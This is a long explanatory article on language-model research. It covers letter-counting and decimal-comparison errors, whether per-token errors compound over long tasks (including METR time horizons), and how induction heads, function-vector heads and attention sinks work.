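Language models are known for miscounting the r's in "strawberry" and for saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Tokenization, the usual explanation, doesn't fully account for either mistake. Models receive pieces of words and numbers instead of single letters and digits, which makes it harder for them to locate a letter in a word or to count letters one by one in a chain of thought. But they learn a good deal about how their tokens are spelled, and separating the letters helps much less when a model has to answer immediately than when it can count in a chain of thought. One model ordered the same decimal tokens correctly or wrongly depending on the rest of the prompt.

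### What the tokenization story predicts

GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry" (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024, *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*). The model looks up one vector, called an embedding, for each piece. The lookup itself doesn't indicate that "berry" has five letters or that two of them are r's. Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, describe tokenization as the most popular explanation of why models miscount letters. The explanation is a toy derivation, though it involves no arithmetic, because it reasons only from the input format and leaves out what the model learns in training.

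If tokenization fully explained these errors, embeddings would contain no information about spelling. The errors would also disappear when the model received a word letter by letter, and they would depend on where the token boundaries fall.

### Spelling in the embeddings

There was evidence against the first prediction before the strawberry question became famous. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?*, trained a probe for each letter of the alphabet to judge from a token's embedding whether the token contains that letter. The probes' average F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed letters and false alarms, was 93.7 on GPT-J's embeddings and 48.4 on random vectors.

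Some of what models know about spelling comes from grammar. About 85 per cent of English adverbs contain a y, compared with 12 per cent of words in general, so a model that has learned that a word is an adverb can infer that it probably contains a y. Kaushal and Mahowald also think that models learn about spelling from seeing related strings split into tokens in different ways.

These probes detect only whether a letter is present, so they could succeed on "berry" without knowing how many r's it has. The order of letters is harder to recover. In *Models In a Spelling Bee* (2021), a probe reproduced a token's whole spelling from its embedding for at most a third of the vocabulary in two older models. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports that models can spell out single tokens, but a linear probe could not recover the characters from the embeddings. Later layers seem to reconstruct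 much of the spelling.

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They compared each probe with the best guess from simpler facts about the word, such as its length. Even when the word appeared in a sentence that was not about spelling, probes on its tokens predicted its first, last and most frequent letters better than this baseline in every model. About 70 per cent of the signal was already in the embeddings. When the researchers asked the model for one of several letter properties, a second signal appeared in the later layers at the position where the model answers. This second signal was stronger in larger models.

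Some of the last-letter result may come from the probe recognising tokens, because a test word could share its final token with a word the probe was trained on. Still, models do have some access to spelling.

### Letter-by-letter input

Xu and Ma tested the second prediction by forcing models to receive each letter of a word as a separate token, which did not noticeably improve counting. Reasoning before answering helped much more, raising GPT-4o's letter-counting score from 82.4 per cent to 100 per cent. However, ordinary words rarely appear as strings of single-letter tokens in training, so the unfamiliar input could have cancelled out a real benefit from separating the letters.

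Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, found that tokenization had a large effect on counting accuracy, mostly when the model used a chain of thought. They asked GPT-4o mini to count the a's in random strings of a's and b's. In the plain version, the tokenizer merged several letters into each token. In the separated version, quotation marks and commas gave every letter its own token. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 strings the model counted correctly.

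| Letters in the string | Plain, direct answer | Separated, direct answer | Plain, chain of thought | Separated, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 30.1 | 50.7 | 45.7 | 96.8 |
| 20–30 | 15.1 | 15.8 | 9.1 | 81.6 |
| 30–40 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 56.1 |

A model that counts in writing has to break each merged token into letters, and one mistake makes the total wrong. Separating the letters removes that step. A model that answers directly has to find the total in a single pass, and separation helped it with short strings but hardly at all with longer ones. The results for counting b's fit the tokenization explanation somewhat better, since direct accuracy at 20 to 30 letters rose from 14.0 to 30.2 per cent. Random strings are also a hard test, because a model has had little chance to learn how their tokens are spelled.

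### Which words models miscount

Fu and colleagues asked eight models to count every letter in each of 10,000 words. GPT-4o, the most accurate, made at least one mistake on 17 per cent of the words. The best predictor of a mistake was the number of repeated letters (the word's length minus its number of distinct letters). Its rank correlation with errors ranged from 0.45 to 0.72 across the models, compared with 0.14 to 0.30 for the number of tokens.

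They also looked at letters that occur exactly twice in a word. If models miscount because they can't access the letters inside a token, two r's in one token should be harder to count than one r in each of two tokens, but the error rates were similar. Most models could detect a letter even when they miscounted it. They rarely reported letters that weren't in the word, and when a letter occurred two or three times, their wrong answers were usually too low.

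Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, found much the same for counting in seven models. Correctness had an average correlation of only −0.05 with the number of tokens, compared with −0.31 with the true count. On average, the models counted a given letter correctly 77.3 per cent of the time, but located its first occurrence only 43.6 per cent of the time and its last 32.4 per cent. GPT-4o was worse at locating letters in longer tokens, so tokenization probably hides some information about position.

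Both studies compare words with one another, and every word reached the models as tokens. If tokenization made counting equally harder for every word, these correlations would not show it. A better test would be to train the same model once on tokens and once on characters.

### Having the count and producing it

A model might also compute the right count and then fail to output it. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested models of up to 9 billion parameters on words in which a letter occurred one, two or three times. The models did little better than the 33 per cent expected from guessing, yet probes on the word's final token recovered the correct count more than 80 per cent of the time in most layers. Datta and colleagues also converted each layer's vectors into output probabilities. In the last layers, a stock answer, such as "1" in Qwen2.5-3B,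 had a higher probability than the right one.

The probe figure is probably too generous. Only a fairly long word can contain the same letter three times, so a probe can partly guess the count from the word's length. Datta and colleagues kept training and test words separate, which prevents memorisation but does not stop a probe from using length. In the first version of Acharya and colleagues' counting task, probes beat the best shortcut in only 2 of 16 models. They then rebuilt the task so that length, the number of repeated letters and the choice of letter no longer revealed the count. In this version, probes beat the remaining baseline of 40 per cent in 14 models, by up to 26 percentage points. Many models therefore hold some information about the count, but less than a raw score of 80 per cent implies.

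Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, tried two ways of repairing a model's output. The first retrained only the part of the output matrix that scores digits. Accuracy on four tasks was then 60.7 to 100 per cent when the model had to produce a digit next, but zero when it could write freely. The second trained small additions to the attention queries and values, and raised accuracy in free text to 83.1 per cent. Garcia concludes that the model "knows the count" but can't express it. The first repair supports this only for answers where the model had to produce a digit next. The second trained 7.67 million parameters, which may have taught the model to count better.

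Models also miscount when spelling is irrelevant. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) traces wrong counts of repeated tokens to single MLPs near the end of the network, which appear to respond to the prompt's format rather than the number of tokens. Removing one changed the wrong answer but did not correct it. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reports two results that token boundaries alone do not predict: different model families gave different wrong totals for the same list, and lists whose words split into more tokens were sometimes easier than lists of common words.

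By November 2025, the leading models could answer the strawberry question. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still getting variants wrong, such as made-up words or "strawberry" with an extra r. These examples are hand-picked screenshots, so they don't show how often the models make such mistakes. The paper also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question itself, so a correct answer is no longer good evidence that a model can count letters.

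### Why 9.11 might look larger than 9.9

The review *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) presents tokenization as the established cause of the decimal error. A tokenizer often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". On this account, the model compares the last tokens and finds that 11 is larger than 9. Another popular explanation is that the training data includes software version numbers, where 9.11 comes after 9.9. The two explanations complement each other, since the tokens make it easy to treat 11 as a whole number and training on version numbers would reward doing so.

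The review adds, correctly, that token IDs encode no magnitude, since they only identify entries in the vocabulary. But a model computes with vectors, and *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that probes could read from these vectors both the size of a number and which of two numbers was larger. The models' own answers were only 50 to 70 per cent correct when the two numbers were in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580.

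*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) also gives causal evidence that a model can compare numbers by size. The model represents each number's magnitude along a particular direction. An attention head copies the first number's information to the second number's position, where the model combines the two. Interventions along these directions control the model's answer. Models may handle decimals differently. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, cites evidence that models represent numbers digit by digit instead.

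### Date neurons, verse neurons and attention heads

In October 2024, the research organisation Transluce presented Monitor, a tool for finding the neurons behind a model's answer and suppressing them. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered that 9.11 was larger than 9.8, the tool found active neurons labelled as responding to dates and Bible verses. Suppressing them corrected the answer. These associations could plausibly explain the error, because 11 September comes after 8 September and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8.

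The intervention is better evidence than an explanation based on tokenization, but interpreting it depends on the neurons' labels. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to write descriptions of every neuron in this Llama model. A neuron labelled "Bible verses" might respond to any two numbers joined by punctuation, including software versions, so these neurons could have contributed to the error even if Bible verses had nothing to do with it.

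Sandoval found that the same model made the same error in one prompt format but answered correctly in another, although the two numbers, and so their tokens, were identical. The tokens alone therefore can't be enough to cause the error. Sandoval then copied the output of the attention heads in layer 10 from a successful run into a failing one, which corrected the answer. Copying in the other direction produced the error. Any eight of the sixteen even-numbered heads were enough to correct the answer, but seven were too few, and odd-numbered heads never worked.

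The details need independent confirmation. The 1,000 successful repairs came from repeating one prompt with random sampling switched off, so they amount to little more than a single observation. The main text lists the question-and-answer format as the one that fails, but an appendix lists it as the one that works. The paper also reports error rates such as 85 and 95 per cent for models it ran ten times each, and ten runs can't produce those rates. The architecture doesn't distinguish even-numbered heads from odd-numbered ones.

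Sandoval's small test on other numbers is awkward for all the explanations:

| Pair | Answer in the failing format | Did the repair work? |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Wrong | Yes |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Wrong | No |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Right | Not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Right | Not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Right | Not needed |

In all five pairs, treating the digits after the point as a whole number gives the wrong order. The explanations based on token pieces and version numbers therefore predict five errors, but the model made only two, both on numbers ending in .11. An association with September 11 would explain the error on 9.11 but not the one on 10.11. Five pairs are too few to establish the cause.

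The neuron and head accounts could both be right. Attention in layer 10 might determine how strongly later neurons respond to the numbers as dates or verses. One test would be to repair the heads and check whether those neurons become less active. Sandoval doesn't report such a test, and none of the twenty SAE features listed in the paper has a label about dates or the Bible. Sandoval tried and failed to steer eight neurons that were more active in the failing format, but chose them for their activity, not their labels, so this doesn't contradict Transluce's result. No independent team appears to have replicated either repair.

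## Do small errors compound until long tasks fail?

Language models succeed less often as tasks get longer, but leading models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a working day or more. A simple derivation multiplies the chances of getting each token right, and suggests that even a small error rate makes a long enough answer almost certain to contain a mistake. That result depends on an assumed error rate, but in trained models the rate varies with their earlier mistakes, whether they reason before answering, and the length of the whole task.

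### The calculation and its assumptions

Yann LeCun, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, presented the argument in a 2023 debate at New York University, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model generates each token from the ones before it. Let e be the probability that a token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

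(1 − e)ⁿ

For an answer of 1,000 tokens, the probability that the whole answer is correct is 0.00004 if the per-token error rate e is 0.01, 0.37 if e is 0.001, and 0.90 if e is 0.0001. The result depends on the assumed error rate, just as derivations of attention dilution depend on the assumed logit gap. LeCun accepted that training can lower e, but argued that removing the problem would require a model that isn't autoregressive.

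According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, LeCun's seminar materials included the condition "assuming independence of errors". Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts that LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. The assumption of a constant rate matters even more. If eₜ is the probability of leaving the set of correct answers at token t, given that the text has not left it before, the answer is correct with probability

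(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ)

This holds whether or not errors are independent, but the probability shrinks exponentially only if the error rates stay high enough. If eₜ were 1/(t + 1)², for example, the probability would stay above a half however long the answer was.

The formula also assumes that a model never corrects its errors. Suppose a model makes a slip at 1 per cent of tokens but catches and repairs 99 per cent of its slips. Its rate of uncorrected errors is then 0.0001, and its chance of producing 1,000 tokens with no uncorrected error rises from 0.00004 to 0.90. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) similarly objects that models can revise an earlier interpretation partway through an answer.

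LeCun's version of the formula refers to a set of correct answers, so it allows for different wordings. People who apply it may still assume that only one answer is acceptable. If they estimate e by comparing a model's tokens with a reference text, they will count harmless synonyms as errors. Many tokens also have almost no chance of being wrong. If only 50 of the 1,000 tokens could go wrong, each with probability 0.01, the answer would be right 61 per cent of the time.

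Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether it describes systems in which a verifier checks the language model's output. If a mathematical model that treats errors as recoverable fits the data from such a system better, the error-compounding formula is the wrong description of it.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

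*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) measures how accuracy changes over a long task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters and answered without a chain of thought.

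All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even with the best model, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs with no mistakes fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, that drop would have taken 69 turns.

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model correctly added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake did not by itself make later turns count as wrong. To find out why accuracy fell, they rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen proportion of wrong answers and tested the model on turn 100.

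Even with a completely correct history, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so input length alone lowered their accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history but also got worse after one with errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and suggest that models continue a pattern of errors much as they continue a pattern of examples in a prompt. The intervention changed the text and not the activations, so it shows that earlier errors cause later ones but not which components are responsible.

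Self-conditioning makes errors compound faster than the formula predicts, but autoregressive models don't always show it. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering had stable accuracy at turn 100, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have made them less likely to simply continue whatever is in the context. Their earlier reasoning was also absent from the history, which may have helped them answer each turn independently. For models without such reasoning, removing the earlier turns reduced self-conditioning, while asking them to check their own answers didn't fully solve it.

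Reasoning also let models complete more steps in one turn. Without a chain of thought, even the largest models could not reliably add more than six numbers. With reasoning, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps at an accuracy of at least 80 per cent, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it left about one uncorrected error per 10,000 steps. Each step may take several tokens, so the rate per token would be lower.

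The same formula can support optimism about long tasks. If p is the accuracy per step, the number of steps a model can complete with probability s is about

ln s / ln p

Raising the per-step accuracy p from 0.99 to 0.999 extends the task a model can finish half the time from 69 steps to 693. Sinha and colleagues argue that small gains on short tests can therefore hide large gains in the length of task a model can finish.

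### A half-life for AI agents

Real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. For each model, METR fits a curve of success against task length, and the model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures difficulty, not how long the model works. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

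Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need. Success then halves with every additional T minutes of task length, where T is the 50 per cent horizon:

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

Ord's model has the same form as LeCun's formula, but Ord estimated the rate from data and measured length in human minutes instead of tokens. The model predicts that the 80 per cent horizon should be 0.32 times the 50 per cent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord judged, without a formal test, that the constant rate fitted roughly as well overall as METR's curve, which has two adjustable numbers instead of one. The constant rate fitted better for some models and worse for others.

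In February 2026, Ord withdrew the proposal after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the time scale. When k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and when k is below 1, the rate falls as a task goes on. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that k was significantly below 1 for every model, and that it was around 0.6 for most models and 0.37 for humans. The table shows the difference this makes.

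| Task length, relative to the 50% horizon | Success with a constant rate (%) | Success with k = 0.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One-eighth | 92 | 82 |
| Half | 71 | 63 |
| Equal | 50 | 50 |
| Twice | 25 | 35 |
| Eight times | 0.4 | 9 |

The curves differ most at the extremes, where there is little data. METR's type of curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull but gave a 99 per cent horizon twenty times as long. Ord concludes that horizons at such high reliability are very uncertain.

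### Failures that belong to particular tasks

The failure rate can fall across tasks even if an agent doesn't become more reliable as it works. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 1,000 minutes on the rest. It succeeds on 75 per cent of 10-minute tasks, 47 per cent of 100-minute tasks and 25 per cent of 1,000-minute tasks. Each task has a constant failure rate, but the overall curve flattens because almost all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

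METR's data suggest that tasks do differ in this way. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If failures were random and every task had the same 50 per cent success rate, six attempts at a task would all have the same outcome only 3 per cent of the time. So GPT-5's success depended largely on something about the task other than its length.

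In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that no Weibull curve fitted to single attempts can rule out a constant or even a rising failure rate within each task. The fit of 0.6 is therefore compatible with agents that get less reliable as they go. Repeated attempts at the same task help because they show how much tasks of equal length differ. When Zhao reanalysed METR's data using repeated attempts, no main analysis gave clear evidence of a falling rate, and several of the strongest models appeared to have a rising one.

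This reading assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if the task ended there. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the previous value by one given number and adds another. Qwen3-8B, reasoning before it answered, attempted 100 chains eight times at each of two lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to step 48. In a second experiment, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8 per cent when they were the last steps and 13.4 per cent when the chain continued.

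Most of this loss seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. With gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, doubling the chain from 48 to 96 steps lowered accuracy on the first 48 steps by 31.5 percentage points, and the longer lists accounted for about half of that drop.

The failure rate wasn't constant within a chain either. With a constant rate, the chance of completing 48 steps would be the square of the chance of completing the first 24. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B's success rate at 48 steps was 49.5 percentage points lower than that. When Zhao gave the model the correct value at step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, its failure rate fell back to about that of a short chain. Dividing a long task can therefore help if something can check the intermediate result. The experiments used synthetic problems and two fairly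 small models, so the size of the effect in METR's tasks is unknown.

### How long the tasks have become

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives GPT-4's estimated time horizon as 4 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, using METR's data file, lists about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it.

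In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described capabilities as getting harder to measure.

The trend is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis handles uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The 80 per cent horizons are much shorter than the 50 per cent ones, but METR (2026) acknowledges that one two-parameter curve produces both, so better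 results on very long tasks can lower a model's 80 per cent horizon.

Horizons this long would require a tiny error rate per token. If a 12-hour task took a model 100,000 tokens, a success rate of 50 per cent would imply an e of about 0.000007. That is more than a thousand times lower than the 0.01 that makes a 1,000-token answer seem almost certain to fail. The models that reached these horizons still generate one token at a time, so the improvement did not require the redesign that LeCun thought necessary.

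Success still falls with task length for these models, and it falls for people too. In METR's data, humans succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and a little over 20 per cent of the time on tasks of 12 hours, where Ord's constant rate would have predicted 6 per cent. The decline therefore isn't specific to autoregressive models. A formula with one fixed error rate per token doesn't explain how fast success falls, or why the same model always completes one two-hour task and always fails another.

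## Which findings from small models carried over to large ones?

Many of the derivations so far went wrong because someone assumed a value for a quantity that training determines in a real model, such as a logit gap or an error rate. Researchers can avoid this by training a small network and analyzing how it works. They have used small networks to correctly predict how large language models copy repeated text, why many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token, and part of how models add numbers. Small networks have been less reliable for predicting how much each mechanism matters in a large model.

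### Induction heads on a repeated sequence

Induction heads, which can complete a repeated name such as "Neel Nanda", also work on meaningless sequences. After K Q M T K, an induction head attends to Q because an earlier layer has marked Q as preceded by K. The head then raises Q's output logit.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) identified induction heads using repeated random sequences, which a model can continue only by copying. They also followed 34 models through training and measured how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next token. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as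 much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

Induction heads formed in the same short period. One-layer models, which can't form them, never improved much. Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous token's key, which does the first head's job without an extra layer. With this change, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all the benefit from the longer context.

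Induction heads can also cause errors. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book, models that had formed induction heads were better at completing "The Dursleys" when the name came up again, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

From this evidence, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. They included heads that match similar tokens as well as identical ones. They called the evidence preliminary, and for large models it was correlational because they had not removed heads from those models. They also acknowledged that another ability, such as combining the work of several layers, might have developed at the same time and caused both changes.

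### Function-vector heads

"In-context learning" has two meanings. Olsson and colleagues used it to mean how much better a model predicts later tokens than earlier ones in ordinary text. Most other researchers mean few-shot learning from examples in the prompt, which the gradient-descent account tried to explain.

Few-shot learning depends heavily on a different set of heads, whose combined output, called a function vector, represents the task. For example, *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) describes how inserting the function vector for antonyms can make a model produce antonyms without any examples in the prompt.

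In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, which makes the examples useless. They replaced one head's output with its average from correct prompts and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. They then neutralised 1 to 20 per cent of the heads and tested the models on 19 few-shot tasks with ten examples each.

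Removing function-vector heads did more harm than removing induction heads, especially in the larger models. Many heads score fairly high as both types, which is why removing induction heads also seemed to matter at first. When Yin and Steinhardt left the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random heads. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, however, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters.

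The two papers measured different things, so they disagree less than they seem to. But a model can score well on one measure and poorly on the other, so the claim about most in-context learning doesn't extend to few-shot tasks. Model size also mattered. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, both kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, so a study of that model alone would have missed the difference between them.

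The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their effect on few-shot answers but selected induction heads by their attention to random tokens. Using separate tasks for selection and testing reduced this bias but did not remove it. Classifying a head as a function-vector head also explains little about how it works. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* reports that some of these heads suppress the right answer.

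Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same pattern in three new models based on a 3-billion-parameter design. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did. One model was standard, one had grown during training by duplicating its layers, and one used the same block of layers twice. Induction heads mattered more in the last two than in the standard model. A mechanism's importance can therefore depend on how developers build the model, even when the size and training data are the same.

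### Does few-shot learning grow out of copying?

In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, but none had changed in the other direction. They speculate that the copying done by induction heads helps a model learn the more abstract function-vector mechanism. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads were strong.

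Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this idea by training a 1-billion-parameter model with no training signal on tokens it could predict by copying from an earlier matching pair, which made up 31.7 per cent of the tokens. After 5,000 steps, the model repeated random sequences correctly 13.3 per cent of the time, compared with 93.7 per cent for a normally trained model. Excluding the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect (93.5 per cent), so the drop in copying wasn't caused by training on fewer tokens.

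In the model with weak copying, only one of the 128 heads ever scored above 80 per cent on the test for induction attention during training, compared with 12 in the normal model. Yet at the end of training the two models did about equally well on 34 tasks that call for a new answer, such as naming a country's capital, averaging 19.5 and 20.6 per cent. When Şahin and colleagues removed examples that happened to share the right answer, the model with weak copying scored higher, at 22.1 per cent compared with 15.1 for the normal model.

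So few-shot learning doesn't require the sudden appearance of many strong induction heads. A weaker form of copying might still help, since the training didn't eliminate it completely. The main results also come from one training run per model, and the accuracies are low.

Induction heads remain essential for copying. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing them reduced accuracy on patterned sequences of tokens to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy also fell sharply in a 3-billion-parameter model but stayed above chance. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) reports that silencing 16 induction heads in a Pythia model cut its accuracy on combinations shown in the prompt from 66 to 26 per cent. Accuracy on new combinations rose only from 3 to 7 per cent, so copying had not been the main obstacle to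 composing new answers.

Models seem to form induction heads because ordinary text contains so much repetition. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, models with a built-in copying component formed only 4 induction heads, while standard models formed 13 to 15.

Heads arranged in a similar way can also pass on something more abstract than a token. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5. A group of heads passes on the instruction to add one, with each head contributing part of it. This supports Olsson and colleagues' suggestion that the copying circuit could have more general uses.

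### The surplus weight in softmax

Researchers call a token an attention sink if it attracts a large share of attention despite having little meaning. The sink is usually the first token, which in many models only marks the start of the text. In a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, it receives almost 80 per cent of the attention, according to Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

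The popular explanation for attention sinks is a toy derivation from the fact that softmax weights sum to one. When no token is relevant to an attention head, the head still can't give every token a weight near zero, so some token has to receive the surplus. Xiao and colleagues suggested this in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), after finding that models broke down when the first few tokens dropped out of the stored context and that keeping four of those tokens restored performance.

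In the same year, Evan Miller proposed a remedy in a blog post, *Attention Is Off By One*. Adding one to the softmax denominator gives

wᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (1 + exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

If a hundred tokens all have a logit of −10, their weights now add up to 0.0045. Ordinary softmax would give each 0.01, for a total of 1.

An attention head can't give every token zero weight because its softmax weights must sum to one. This doesn't explain why the excess weight collects on one token, since the head could also spread it evenly, or why that token changes the output so little.

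### A small model of an idle head

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer transformer on a synthetic language. In this language, the next character usually depends only on the current one, but after any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), it is a copy of the character before the trigger. The MLP learned the ordinary transitions and the attention head learned the copying. At a trigger, the head attended to the character it had to copy. Everywhere else, it attended to the start marker, whose value vector was very small, so the head added almost nothing to the residual stream.

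Guo and colleagues then worked out how this pattern develops. Let α be the start marker's attention logit, and let the other M tokens have logits of zero. The marker's weight is e^α / (e^α + M). When the MLP already predicts the next character correctly, anything the head copies from the other tokens makes the prediction worse, so training raises α to reduce their weight. The pressure weakens as α grows, roughly in proportion to e^(−2α), which gives

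α ≈ ½ ln t

after a training time of t. The more weight the marker receives, the more harm a large value vector there would do, so training shrinks that vector. The smaller vector in turn makes the marker a safer place for surplus weight. Replacing softmax with ReLU, which can give every token a weight of zero, prevented the sink from forming.

This account makes predictions about full-sized models, and Guo and colleagues tested several on checkpoints from the training of OLMo-7B, an open model:

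| Prediction | Small networks | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The sink's value vector shrinks during training | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Different tokens all give the sink nearly the same logit | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| The sink's lead in logits grows like ln t | Confirmed | Inconclusive |

They also predicted that the same head would be idle on some texts and active on others. In Llama 2 7B, they found a head that attended mostly to the first token in Wikipedia articles but not in computer code. Removing it made the model clearly worse at predicting code but had little effect on Wikipedia. Barbero and colleagues describe an even closer match in Gemma 7B, where one head attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the start marker.

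*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that a one-layer softmax model must form a sink to do well on a similar trigger task, while ReLU attention can solve the task without one. The theorem doesn't cover language modelling, so it is narrower than the title. But *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that replacing softmax with a sigmoid prevented sinks in language models of up to a billion parameters.

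### Do sinks keep tokens from blending together?

Barbero and colleagues ask what sinks do for the whole model. Every attention layer mixes information between tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors could become too similar to distinguish. A head that attends to the first token adds little to this mixing. In Gemma 7B, changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best", altered the other tokens' vectors much more without the start marker than with it.

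Removing the marker also gives the model an unfamiliar input, which may account for some of the difference. Barbero and colleagues also predicted that larger models, and models trained on longer texts, would have stronger sinks. Both predictions were correct, which supports their account, and in Llama 3.1 405B about 80 per cent of heads had a strong sink. Guo and colleagues' account could also explain the effect of size, because a larger model may have more specialised heads that are idle most of the time.

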